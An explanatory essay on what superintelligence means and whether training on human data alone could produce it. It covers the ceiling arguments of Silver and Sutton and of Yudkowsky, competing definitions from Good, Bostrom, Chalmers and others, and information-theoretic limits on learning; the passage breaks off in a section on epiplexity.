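# What superintelligence means, and whether it can be trained on human data alone

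## What is the dispute about human data?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that exceeds all humans across nearly all cognitive fields, though authors set the threshold differently. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large language models or are built on them, and these models first learn to predict text and code that people wrote. Researchers disagree about how capable a system can become from this training. Some defend the ceiling claim that a system that learns only from human data cannot exceed humans in general, so going further requires trial and error and experiment. Others answer that predicting human data can be harder than producing it, and that nothing in the prediction task limits a learner to human level.

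Part of this disagreement comes from loose terms. People use "trained on human data" to describe both a program that has only been trained to predict existing web pages and one that has since written millions of pieces of software and received feedback on which ones ran. The training methods therefore need explaining before the arguments.

### From predicting text to trial and error

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rarer one, so "cat" might be one token and "unperplexed" three or four. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large collection of text. At each position, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so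 that it would have given the actual next token a higher probability. At first, the model gives every token almost the same probability of following "The capital of France is", but by the end of pretraining it gives nearly all the probability to "Paris". Engineers call the result a base model.

Log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss) measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its surprise at that token is −log₂ *p*, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token, so a text of just those two tokens has a log-perplexity of two bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity, here 4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*,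 the company's log-perplexity on its own internal code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.91 with GPT-4 and then below 0.8. Such figures can be used to compare models only on the same text. Nobody expects log-perplexity to reach zero, since even a perfect reader could not know which of several sensible words a writer would pick.

Pretraining closely resembles imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. A chess program trained this way on grandmasters' games learns to play whatever the grandmaster played in each position. Training rewards it for matching that move, even when it was a blunder. Developers also use imitation learning on language models when they pay people to write good answers and train the model to produce similar ones.

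Human ratings work differently because the rater only has to recognise the better answer, not be able to write it. For example, the model writes two answers to a medical question and a doctor picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind.

Ratings usually enter through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to more reward. The reward can come from a person's opinion, as with the doctor, or from an outcome. In self-play, the outcome is the result of a game against a copy of the same system. A Go program that learns this way needs no human games, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. In other cases, the reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. Examples include a set of software tests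 and a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, combined human data with data it generated itself. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

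### Three readings of "human data alone"

Language models now pass through most of these stages. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the dispute from July 2026, describes a sequence of pretraining on human writing, polishing with feedback from people and increasingly from other AIs, and practice on specific tasks by reinforcement learning. So the question whether human data alone could be enough has at least three readings:

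- (A) The system passively predicts a fixed record that people made, and does nothing else. A base model is the pure case.
- (B) The system does the same and also learns from human demonstrations and ratings. The first ChatGPT was roughly of this kind.
- (C) The system does all of that and also learns by trial and error in environments that people built, such as games, proof checkers and programming tasks with tests.

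Strictly speaking, reading C goes beyond human data. People wrote the rules of Go and the code of the proof checker, but the games and proofs that a learner produces with them are its own experience. Reading C still belongs here because many people describe such systems as products of human data, and because humans set up everything the training touches. Separating the readings also prevents the common mistake of treating a new theorem proved by a type C system as a refutation of doubts about type A.

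Records of nature are a separate case. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins and learned to do so from shapes that laboratories had measured. People chose the proteins and ran the instruments, but no person decided how a protein folds, so a model that learns from the measurements is not copying anyone's opinion. Weather readings are similar. The boundary between such records and human writing is not sharp, because web pages and scientific papers contain many rainfall tables and laboratory results. Even on the narrowest reading of "human data", then, a base model learns from many facts that people recorded but did not determine.

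### Silver and Sutton's argument for a ceiling

The main statement of the ceiling claim is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver and Richard Sutton, a short position paper that reports no new experiments and is a preprint of a book chapter. It describes an era of simulation, when programs mastered games by trial and error, then the era of human data, that of large language models, and an era of experience that is now beginning. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its programs for Go and other board games. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Both now have a financial stake in the thesis. Silver has started Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), and Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's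 *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Silver and Sutton's central claim is guarded. They write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities competently, but that "in isolation" it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". This is a claim about what is likely, it applies only to imitation with nothing added, and it allows for superhuman performance on some topics. Later in the same paper, they write of current methods, without hedging, that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The second claim is much easier to refute, so critics should say which one they are attacking.

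The paper runs several arguments together. They are worth pulling apart, because each could fail while the others stand.

1. Copying cannot beat the teacher. A system whose whole aim is to match what people do earns nothing for doing better, so imitation should bring it to competence and leave it there.
2. New discoveries are not in the data. Theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made yet lie outside every existing record, however large.
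3. Human judges cannot reward what they fail to appreciate. If an expert scores a proposal before anyone tries it, a better strategy that the expert underrates will lose, and training will steer the system away from it.
4. Errors come along with the knowledge. A system that learns to reason from human thought takes over its false assumptions, and only tests against the world can expose them.
5. Good data is running out. Developers have already used, or soon will have used, most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system.

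The argument about judges bears on reading B. Silver and Sutton object to prejudgement, where a person rates an action without seeing its consequences, but not to human reactions in general. A pastry chef who marks a recipe on paper is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides what they call a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the action's consequences. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They also write only that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling on performance.

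They illustrate inherited error with a thought experiment. An agent that had learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from people 1,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of God. An agent that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one that had learned from people 50 years ago would have used quantum mechanics. They argue that each advance required forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising principles in light of the results.

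*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, contains a related argument. Its co-author Alexander Lerchner suggests that a model with only the science from before Newton could hardly arrive at general relativity, because it would lack necessary concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Isshiki (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」*, gives a summary for Japanese readers. The problem for Lerchner's model is missing concepts, rather than the false beliefs that Silver and Sutton's agent has no way to detect.

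The worry about supply is the most widely heard of the five. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, was speaking of "peak data" in 2024. This worry is also the least philosophical, because a shortage of text slows everyone down but is little evidence of whether a better learner could get more out of the existing text. Genewein and colleagues list the shortage as a possible blocker, but think that developers may get past it fairly smoothly with data that systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. Silver and Sutton recommend the same remedy.

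It is less clear how much of their case holds under reading C. They cite AlphaProof as an early sign of the new era, and it began with human proofs and then practised against a checker that people built. But they also write that the game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

Sutton has since put the point differently, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argues that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing candidates, testing them and keeping the good ones. In his view, a purely generative model produces plenty of candidates but can't tell which are good, so a valuable novelty "flickers away and is lost". The objection no longer applies if the model has a test, such as whether a game ends in checkmate, a proof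 is valid or a program runs. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs on a language model, and Sutton counts it among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". This version of his argument is less about the data than about whether anything checks the output.

Silver also objects that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have fails to answer "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". He said this in a talk in Heidelberg in September 2025, where he showed a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down again (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). Someone could accept that a base model might outperform every human and still share this objection.

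### The argument that prediction has no human ceiling

Other researchers, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, believe that language models can still go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. They can point out that making the models larger has kept improving them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the later training stages mostly draw out abilities the models already gained in pretraining.

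The best-known argument on this side comes from Yudkowsky (2023), who fears superintelligence. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting the next word of all the text on the internet can require more intelligence than even the smartest of its writers has. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list picked 101 and 103 and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on it. Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to predict such a line. He uses the example to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

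In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky put the claim more exactly, saying that being an actual human is not enough to solve the task these models train on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence for this, at least for single tokens. In the study, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same material, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and stayed near the average. Some of the gap may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

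That result shows that the people who write text are poor at predicting it, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But in 2022 these models were still worse than people at answering questions and writing code, so their large lead in prediction had not yet made them generally superior. Even if a task has no upper limit, that does not guarantee that a network trained on it will keep gaining abilities. A network can lower its log-perplexity for a long time by learning spelling, style and common facts, and it may never acquire the rare abilities needed to predict the hardest lines. The prime number example does not show whether training gives real networks those abilities.

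## What counts as superintelligence?

A model that predicts the next token better than any human has exceeded humans at one task. Before asking whether human data could take a system further, we need to decide how many other tasks it must do better than humans, which humans to compare it with, by how much it must outperform them, and under what conditions. Researchers who define superintelligence answer these questions differently, often without saying so.

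### The main definitions

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *The Singularity* (2010) as the source of the argument for an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so a machine that surpasses everyone at all of them could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design still better ones. Good's definition covers both engineering and poetry, but his argument depends far more on superiority in engineering.

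The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among the fields he named were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether it would be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not regard them as intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for instance.

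Bostrom later changed his wording. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and no longer mentions the best brains. A system with one weak field could therefore meet the 2014 definition but not the 2009 one.

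The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as people think better than other animals. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom held that each form suits different tasks but could eventually produce the others. The collective form softens his 1998 verdict by allowing groups to qualify, though today's companies still don't, because they don't outperform every existing cognitive system.

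Chalmers distinguishes three grades of AI. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far beyond the most intelligent human. He suggests that this last gap should be at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He also assumes that extra speed alone adds no intelligence. A copy of a physicist's mind running a million times faster would therefore be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but Chalmers would count it as exactly as intelligent as the physicist.

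Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, grades performance within a single domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
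- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Optimal performance is enough because at some tasks no machine can do much better than people. For example, a careful child can play noughts and crosses without ever losing, so no machine could ever be ultraintelligent if Good's "far surpass" were read literally.

Arbital adds a test for people who think they have spotted a mistake by a superintelligence. The system's estimates should be at least as good as those of "every human and human group". It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human should be able to predict whether its estimate will be too high or too low, just as no outsider can reliably predict a 20% rise in Microsoft's shares. Similarly, if a person can think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one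 it is supposedly following, either it is following another plan or it is not superintelligent.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The middle levels correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Level 5, superhuman, means outperforming 100% of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. The grid labels superhuman general AI "Artificial Superintelligence" and lists it as not yet achieved.

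### Four choices behind the definitions

Most of the disagreement comes down to the comparison class, the breadth, the margin, and the time and tools that each side may use.

| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Margin | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | Not stated |
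| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | As a human over a mouse | Speed alone does not count |
| Arbital | All humans and human groups | All cognitive domains | Significant, unless already optimal | Not stated |
| Levels of AGI, level 5 | 100% of humans | A wide range of tasks | Any | Not stated |

Definitions of superintelligence compare machines with anyone from the typical person to all of humanity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) critiques the idea that self-improving AI will quickly leave people behind, and states that idea in terms of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than "the average human". Genewein and colleagues ask which humans to use for the comparison but leave the details to others. They set AGI at roughly the level of the median person and require superintelligence to far surpass that level. At the other end,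 *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building superintelligence, describes intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans" could perform.

Two standards between these extremes are easy to confuse: outperforming the most intelligent human and outperforming the best human in each field. No single person is the best living mathematician, surgeon and novelist, so a system could outperform the most intelligent human at everything and still do worse than a specialist in each field.

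A human group is also an imprecise standard of comparison, because its ability may depend on how it is organised. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter argued that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If poor organisation is the cause, a well-run scientific community would be far harder to outperform than the present one, so a definition that mentions human groups should specify whether it means groups as they are or as they could be.

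Most authors agree that superhuman ability in one field is not enough. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and require superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. The choice between "every" and "practically every" field matters because it decides whether a single persistent weakness disqualifies a system. The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the fields, since mathematics could count as one field or forty.

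The margin is the hardest of the four to define, since "much smarter" has no meaning without a scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of it. If the best doctor diagnoses 99% of cases correctly and a machine diagnoses 99.9% correctly, the machine is ahead by less than one percentage point, but it also makes a tenth as many mistakes.

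*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces the adjective with a statistic. For each family of tasks, evaluators average the system's lead over a team of experts and divide it by the standard error, which is the spread of the lead from task to task divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

margin = average lead ÷ (spread ÷ √number of tasks)

A rule might count a system as superhuman in a family if its margin there is at least 2, and as a superintelligence if it reaches that margin in every family tested. Such a rule can be checked, but the margin measures how sure the evaluators are of a lead rather than how large the lead is. If the lead is half a point out of 100 and the spread is 10 points, the margin is 0.5 with 100 tasks and 2 with 1,600, so a trivial lead would count as superhuman on the longer test.

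The same scale is unusual in specifying the conditions, giving both sides identical tasks, infrastructure and price caps. Most authors leave out time and tools, though their examples often assume something about them. Bostrom's remark about the scientific community depends on how much time is allowed, because given a year the community could answer many questions far better than any one person. *Superintelligence 5* gives a similar example, in which a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. Short deadlines favour a fast individual, while a team does better on long projects that people can divide.

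Bostrom lists notepads and spreadsheets among the aids that raise people's effective intelligence, so "the best human brain" is harder to surpass with a laptop than without one. Aids built into the brain put a person on the machine's side of the comparison. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) allowed that a human brain with extra circuitry could be a superintelligence. Chalmers likewise fixed the human baseline at current standards and classed people with brain implants as artificial.

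### A system that beats individuals and loses to teams

Suppose a system outperforms the best living person in nine of ten fields, including mathematics, medicine and programming. In the tenth, negotiation, the most skilled people still do better. In all ten fields, a well-organised team of specialists outperforms the system when both have three months.

The system is not an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, because some people negotiate better than it does. Good compared the machine with individuals, so the teams are irrelevant to his definition. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, nine fields out of ten might amount to "practically every field" if the leads were large, but he named social skills, which include negotiating, as one of the fields that count. If the weak field were wine tasting instead, there would be a good case that the system met this definition. Whether it met his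 2009 wording, "every significant cognitive domain", would depend on whether wine tasting is significant.

The system is probably an AI+ for Chalmers, although that depends on how heavily his overall measure weights negotiation. It is hardly an AI++. No team of mice could outthink a person, however well organised, so a system that loses to a team of people is not as far above them as people are above mice. It fails Arbital's standard both in negotiation and against the teams. It also falls short under *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* and *Keep the Future Human*, because groups can do things it cannot. On the Levels of AGI grid, its rating depends on whether the chosen range of tasks includes negotiation, and its losses to teams do not count.

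If the owner runs a thousand copies of the system and has them divide the work as the specialists do, the copies might well beat the team. They could then count as one superintelligence under Bostrom's collective form, even though the owner has only added computers and no copy has learned anything new.

### Definitions without a human yardstick

All these definitions use people as the measuring stick. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one that does not. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

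Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. So an agent that earns full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other gains about a thousand times as much as an agent that does the reverse. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. It also stops an infinite sum from growing without limit.

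Both people and thermostats would have a score on this scale. A superintelligence would be anything that scored well above the highest-scoring human, though the human score has no special status in the formula. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer can run.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even with faster computers. Finding K means finding the shortest program that simulates an environment, which requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running however long one waits, and one of them might yet turn out to simulate the environment. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Researchers can estimate the score from a sample of environments, but program length depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed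 in 2015 that the choice of language can change agents' scores drastically.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can make a system skilled at a particular task with enough training data or hand-written rules, and the result may be useless at anything else. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

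*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar idea into a goal for the field. It proposes judging systems by how quickly and efficiently they learn important new skills under realistic resource limits, whether or not people have those skills. This standard doesn't depend on a list of human tasks, but someone still has to decide which skills are important.

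### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The same paper argues that human intelligence is "a collection of specialized capabilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures", so there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to be good at the same things. If so, "more intelligent than humans" might be no more meaningful than "more athletic than animals".

Psychologists have argued about a version of this for a century. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute the pattern to a general factor, *g*. Others regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Chalmers points out that the correlations found among people need not hold among machines. Experience with AI supports this caution. Current models are already superhuman on many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the same of any system that reaches the median human level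 in general.

Chalmers replies that his argument does not require general intelligence. It needs one capacity that helps to create more of itself, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming ability might be the first, since a system that programs well may be able to write one that programs even better, and some kind of scientific reasoning might be the second. Whether the two rise together is an empirical question, though he thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

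The objection most weakens definitions like AI+ and AI++, which assume a single ranking. Bostrom and Arbital compare machines and people field by field, so they need a list of fields and a fair test in each, but no overall score. Few fair tests exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), in which Google researchers propose a framework for measuring cognitive abilities, says the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers even to communicate progress.

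### How OpenAI and the White House use the word

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It does not define superintelligence or specify which people it means. OpenAI treats how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a choice for society, and calls it one of the most consequential questions of our time. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow", so the human baseline moves, whereas Chalmers held it fixed.

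OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is poorly suited to setting a limit relative to people, because GPT-3 already predicted text better than they do. Superintelligence would have arrived by 2020 if models and people were compared directly on this measure. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but somebody would have to decide separately which value is too far above people.

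The US government has gone further and now uses the word without any standard of comparison. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as the old one in an existing statute. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains, so the term includes spam filters. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

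The White House's reason for replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" touches on the dispute about human data. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a fact sheet in which officials argue that the old term implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence". They offer no evidence that the systems have stopped imitating people, and no threshold that a system must pass to qualify for the new one.

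On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, independent outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not define super intelligence. The duties apply to any company "training and deploying frontier models", so they do not depend on whether a model outperforms any person.

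The official usage may spread. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the term mandatory. Companies might then use "super intelligence" in reports to shareholders even when they are only describing a chatbot.

### What the choice of definition does to the human-data question

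None of these definitions mentions human data or requires a system to have learned in a particular way. Bostrom left the implementation open. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument, and Morris and colleagues made it a principle to look at capabilities rather than processes. The nearest exception is *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which also requires sustained self-improvement but does not specify who wrote the training data. Definitions alone therefore can't establish the ceiling claim, which has to be about what training on human data can produce.

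How hard the claim is to defend depends on the definition. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities competently. Running such an imitation a thousand times faster would produce a limited form of speed superintelligence, and running a million well-coordinated copies might produce a collective one. Neither system would have to think of anything that its teachers could not have thought of with more time or more colleagues. Silver and Sutton's argument that a copy cannot beat its teacher is really about quality superintelligence.

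It matters nearly as much whom the model is compared with. A model that has learned from doctors, lawyers and programmers can know more than the average member of any of these professions because it has read the work of all three. To beat the best individual in each field, it has to outdo the most expert person it learned from in that person's own subject. Beating humanity's best organised groups is harder still, because the scientific community wrote much of the training data and can also run new experiments during the comparison. A model that isn't allowed to run experiments will lose on every question that only an experiment can answer. But if it is allowed to, it gains experience of its own, and a purist could object that it no longer relies on human data alone.

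The breadth of a definition and the margin it requires also affect how hard it would be to reach superintelligence from human data. If a definition covers every cognitive domain, a single skill that people rarely write down could keep a text-trained model below the threshold. A definition that requires only "practically every field" leaves room for a few such gaps. A model might gain a small lead over an expert by making fewer mistakes. A lead like a person's over a mouse would be harder to get, because the human record contains no examples of such thinking to copy. The only reason to expect it from prediction is an argument like Yudkowsky's, that predicting people can take more intelligence than being one.

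Chollet's measure of intelligence comes closest to settling by definition whether human data is enough. It rates a system lower the more experience the system needs to reach a given skill, wherever that experience came from. By this standard, a model that needed vastly more text than a person to reach the same skill would be less intelligent than the person. To be superintelligent, a model would have to learn new things more efficiently than people do, so even one that surpassed every expert might not qualify.

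The most useful standard for testing the ceiling claim is that a system must clearly outperform the best individual in each of nearly all cognitive fields, when both have ordinary tools and similar time. A system cannot meet this standard through extra speed or extra copies alone, but it does not have to outperform science as a whole. To meet it, a system that learned only by imitation would have to become better than its best teacher in almost every subject, which Silver and Sutton doubt it can do.

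## Does information theory stop a learner from exceeding its source?

Silver and Sutton base their doubts about imitation on how people and machines make discoveries. A more general argument is that a language model can contain only what people put into the text it learns from, and that no amount of processing can add to it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* responds to a party guest who reasoned this way, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* treats it as a common view that a model can't surpass the smartest people who wrote its training text.

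Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has three theorems that resemble the argument that a learner cannot exceed its source. None of them limits how skilled a learner can become.

### What the theorems prove

One theorem sets a floor under log-perplexity. Let Q be the true distribution of the data, meaning how often the source produces each text x, and let P be the model's distribution. Then

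E_Q[−log₂ P(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖P) ≥ H(Q)

The left side is the model's expected surprise at a text from the source, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the log-perplexity. H(Q), the entropy of the source, is the expected surprise of a perfect predictor. D(Q‖P) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q, so the best possible predictor of human text has exactly the distribution of human text.

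Suppose a grandmaster reaches the same chess position many times, plays the winning move in 70% of games and blunders in the other 30%. A model that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected surprise of 0.88 bits. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 would play better chess, but its expected surprise is 1.10 bits, so training would push it back towards the grandmaster's frequencies. No model can have a lower expected surprise than one that matches those frequencies, which is the precise version of the claim that copying cannot beat the teacher. But this limits only how well a model can predict the moves. A player who always chose either model's most likely move would never blunder in this position.

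The data-processing inequality is about what a text reveals. Let W be some fact about the world, X a text and Y anything computed from the text, such as a trained model. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If a patient's notes contain no trace of her blood type, no model can work it out from the notes. That is a real limit on learning from a fixed record, and faster computers do not remove it. But the inequality rules out nothing when the text already settles the question. A text that prints the product of two primes leaves no uncertainty about what the primes are, so the inequality allows a reader to recover both. It gives no indication of how long that would take.

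The last of the three uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the same shortest-program length as in Legg and Hutter's formula. If a deterministic program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. If x is the training text and f is the training procedure, including the seed for its random numbers, then f(x) is the trained model. The model therefore contains at most as much of this kind of information as the text and the training program together.

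But Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to skill. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a page. It searches every possible sequence of legal moves to the end of the game, then picks a move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish the search, but the program is far shorter than a large collection of beginners' games. An upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't limit how well a system plays.

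All three theorems ignore how much computation a problem takes, and for many hard problems computation is the only obstacle. The usual axioms of mathematics implied Fermat's Last Theorem long before Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. A short program could have found a proof by listing every valid deduction from the axioms, given an absurd amount of time. By Kolmogorov's measure, Wiles therefore added almost no information, though mathematicians rightly thought he had added a lot. AlphaZero raises the same difficulty, since the rules of chess and its learning algorithm are short but its network stores megabytes of chess knowledge.

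### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that depends on how much computing the observer can do. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected surprise of the data under that program. A longer program is better only if it saves more bits of surprise than it adds in length. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, the part the observer has to treat as random.

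A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that treats every sequence as equally likely. A million alternating zeros and ones have little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. If it turns 128 random bits into a million, the output contains 128 bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, who can try every seed. For an observer with realistic limits, it contains nearly a million. The deterministic program has therefore created information for that observer, but almost all of it is noise and not worth learning.

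Finzi and colleagues use the measure to resolve three apparent paradoxes, in which the classical theory supports a statement that experience seems to contradict:

1. Deterministic processing cannot increase information. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and developers improve models with data that other models generated.
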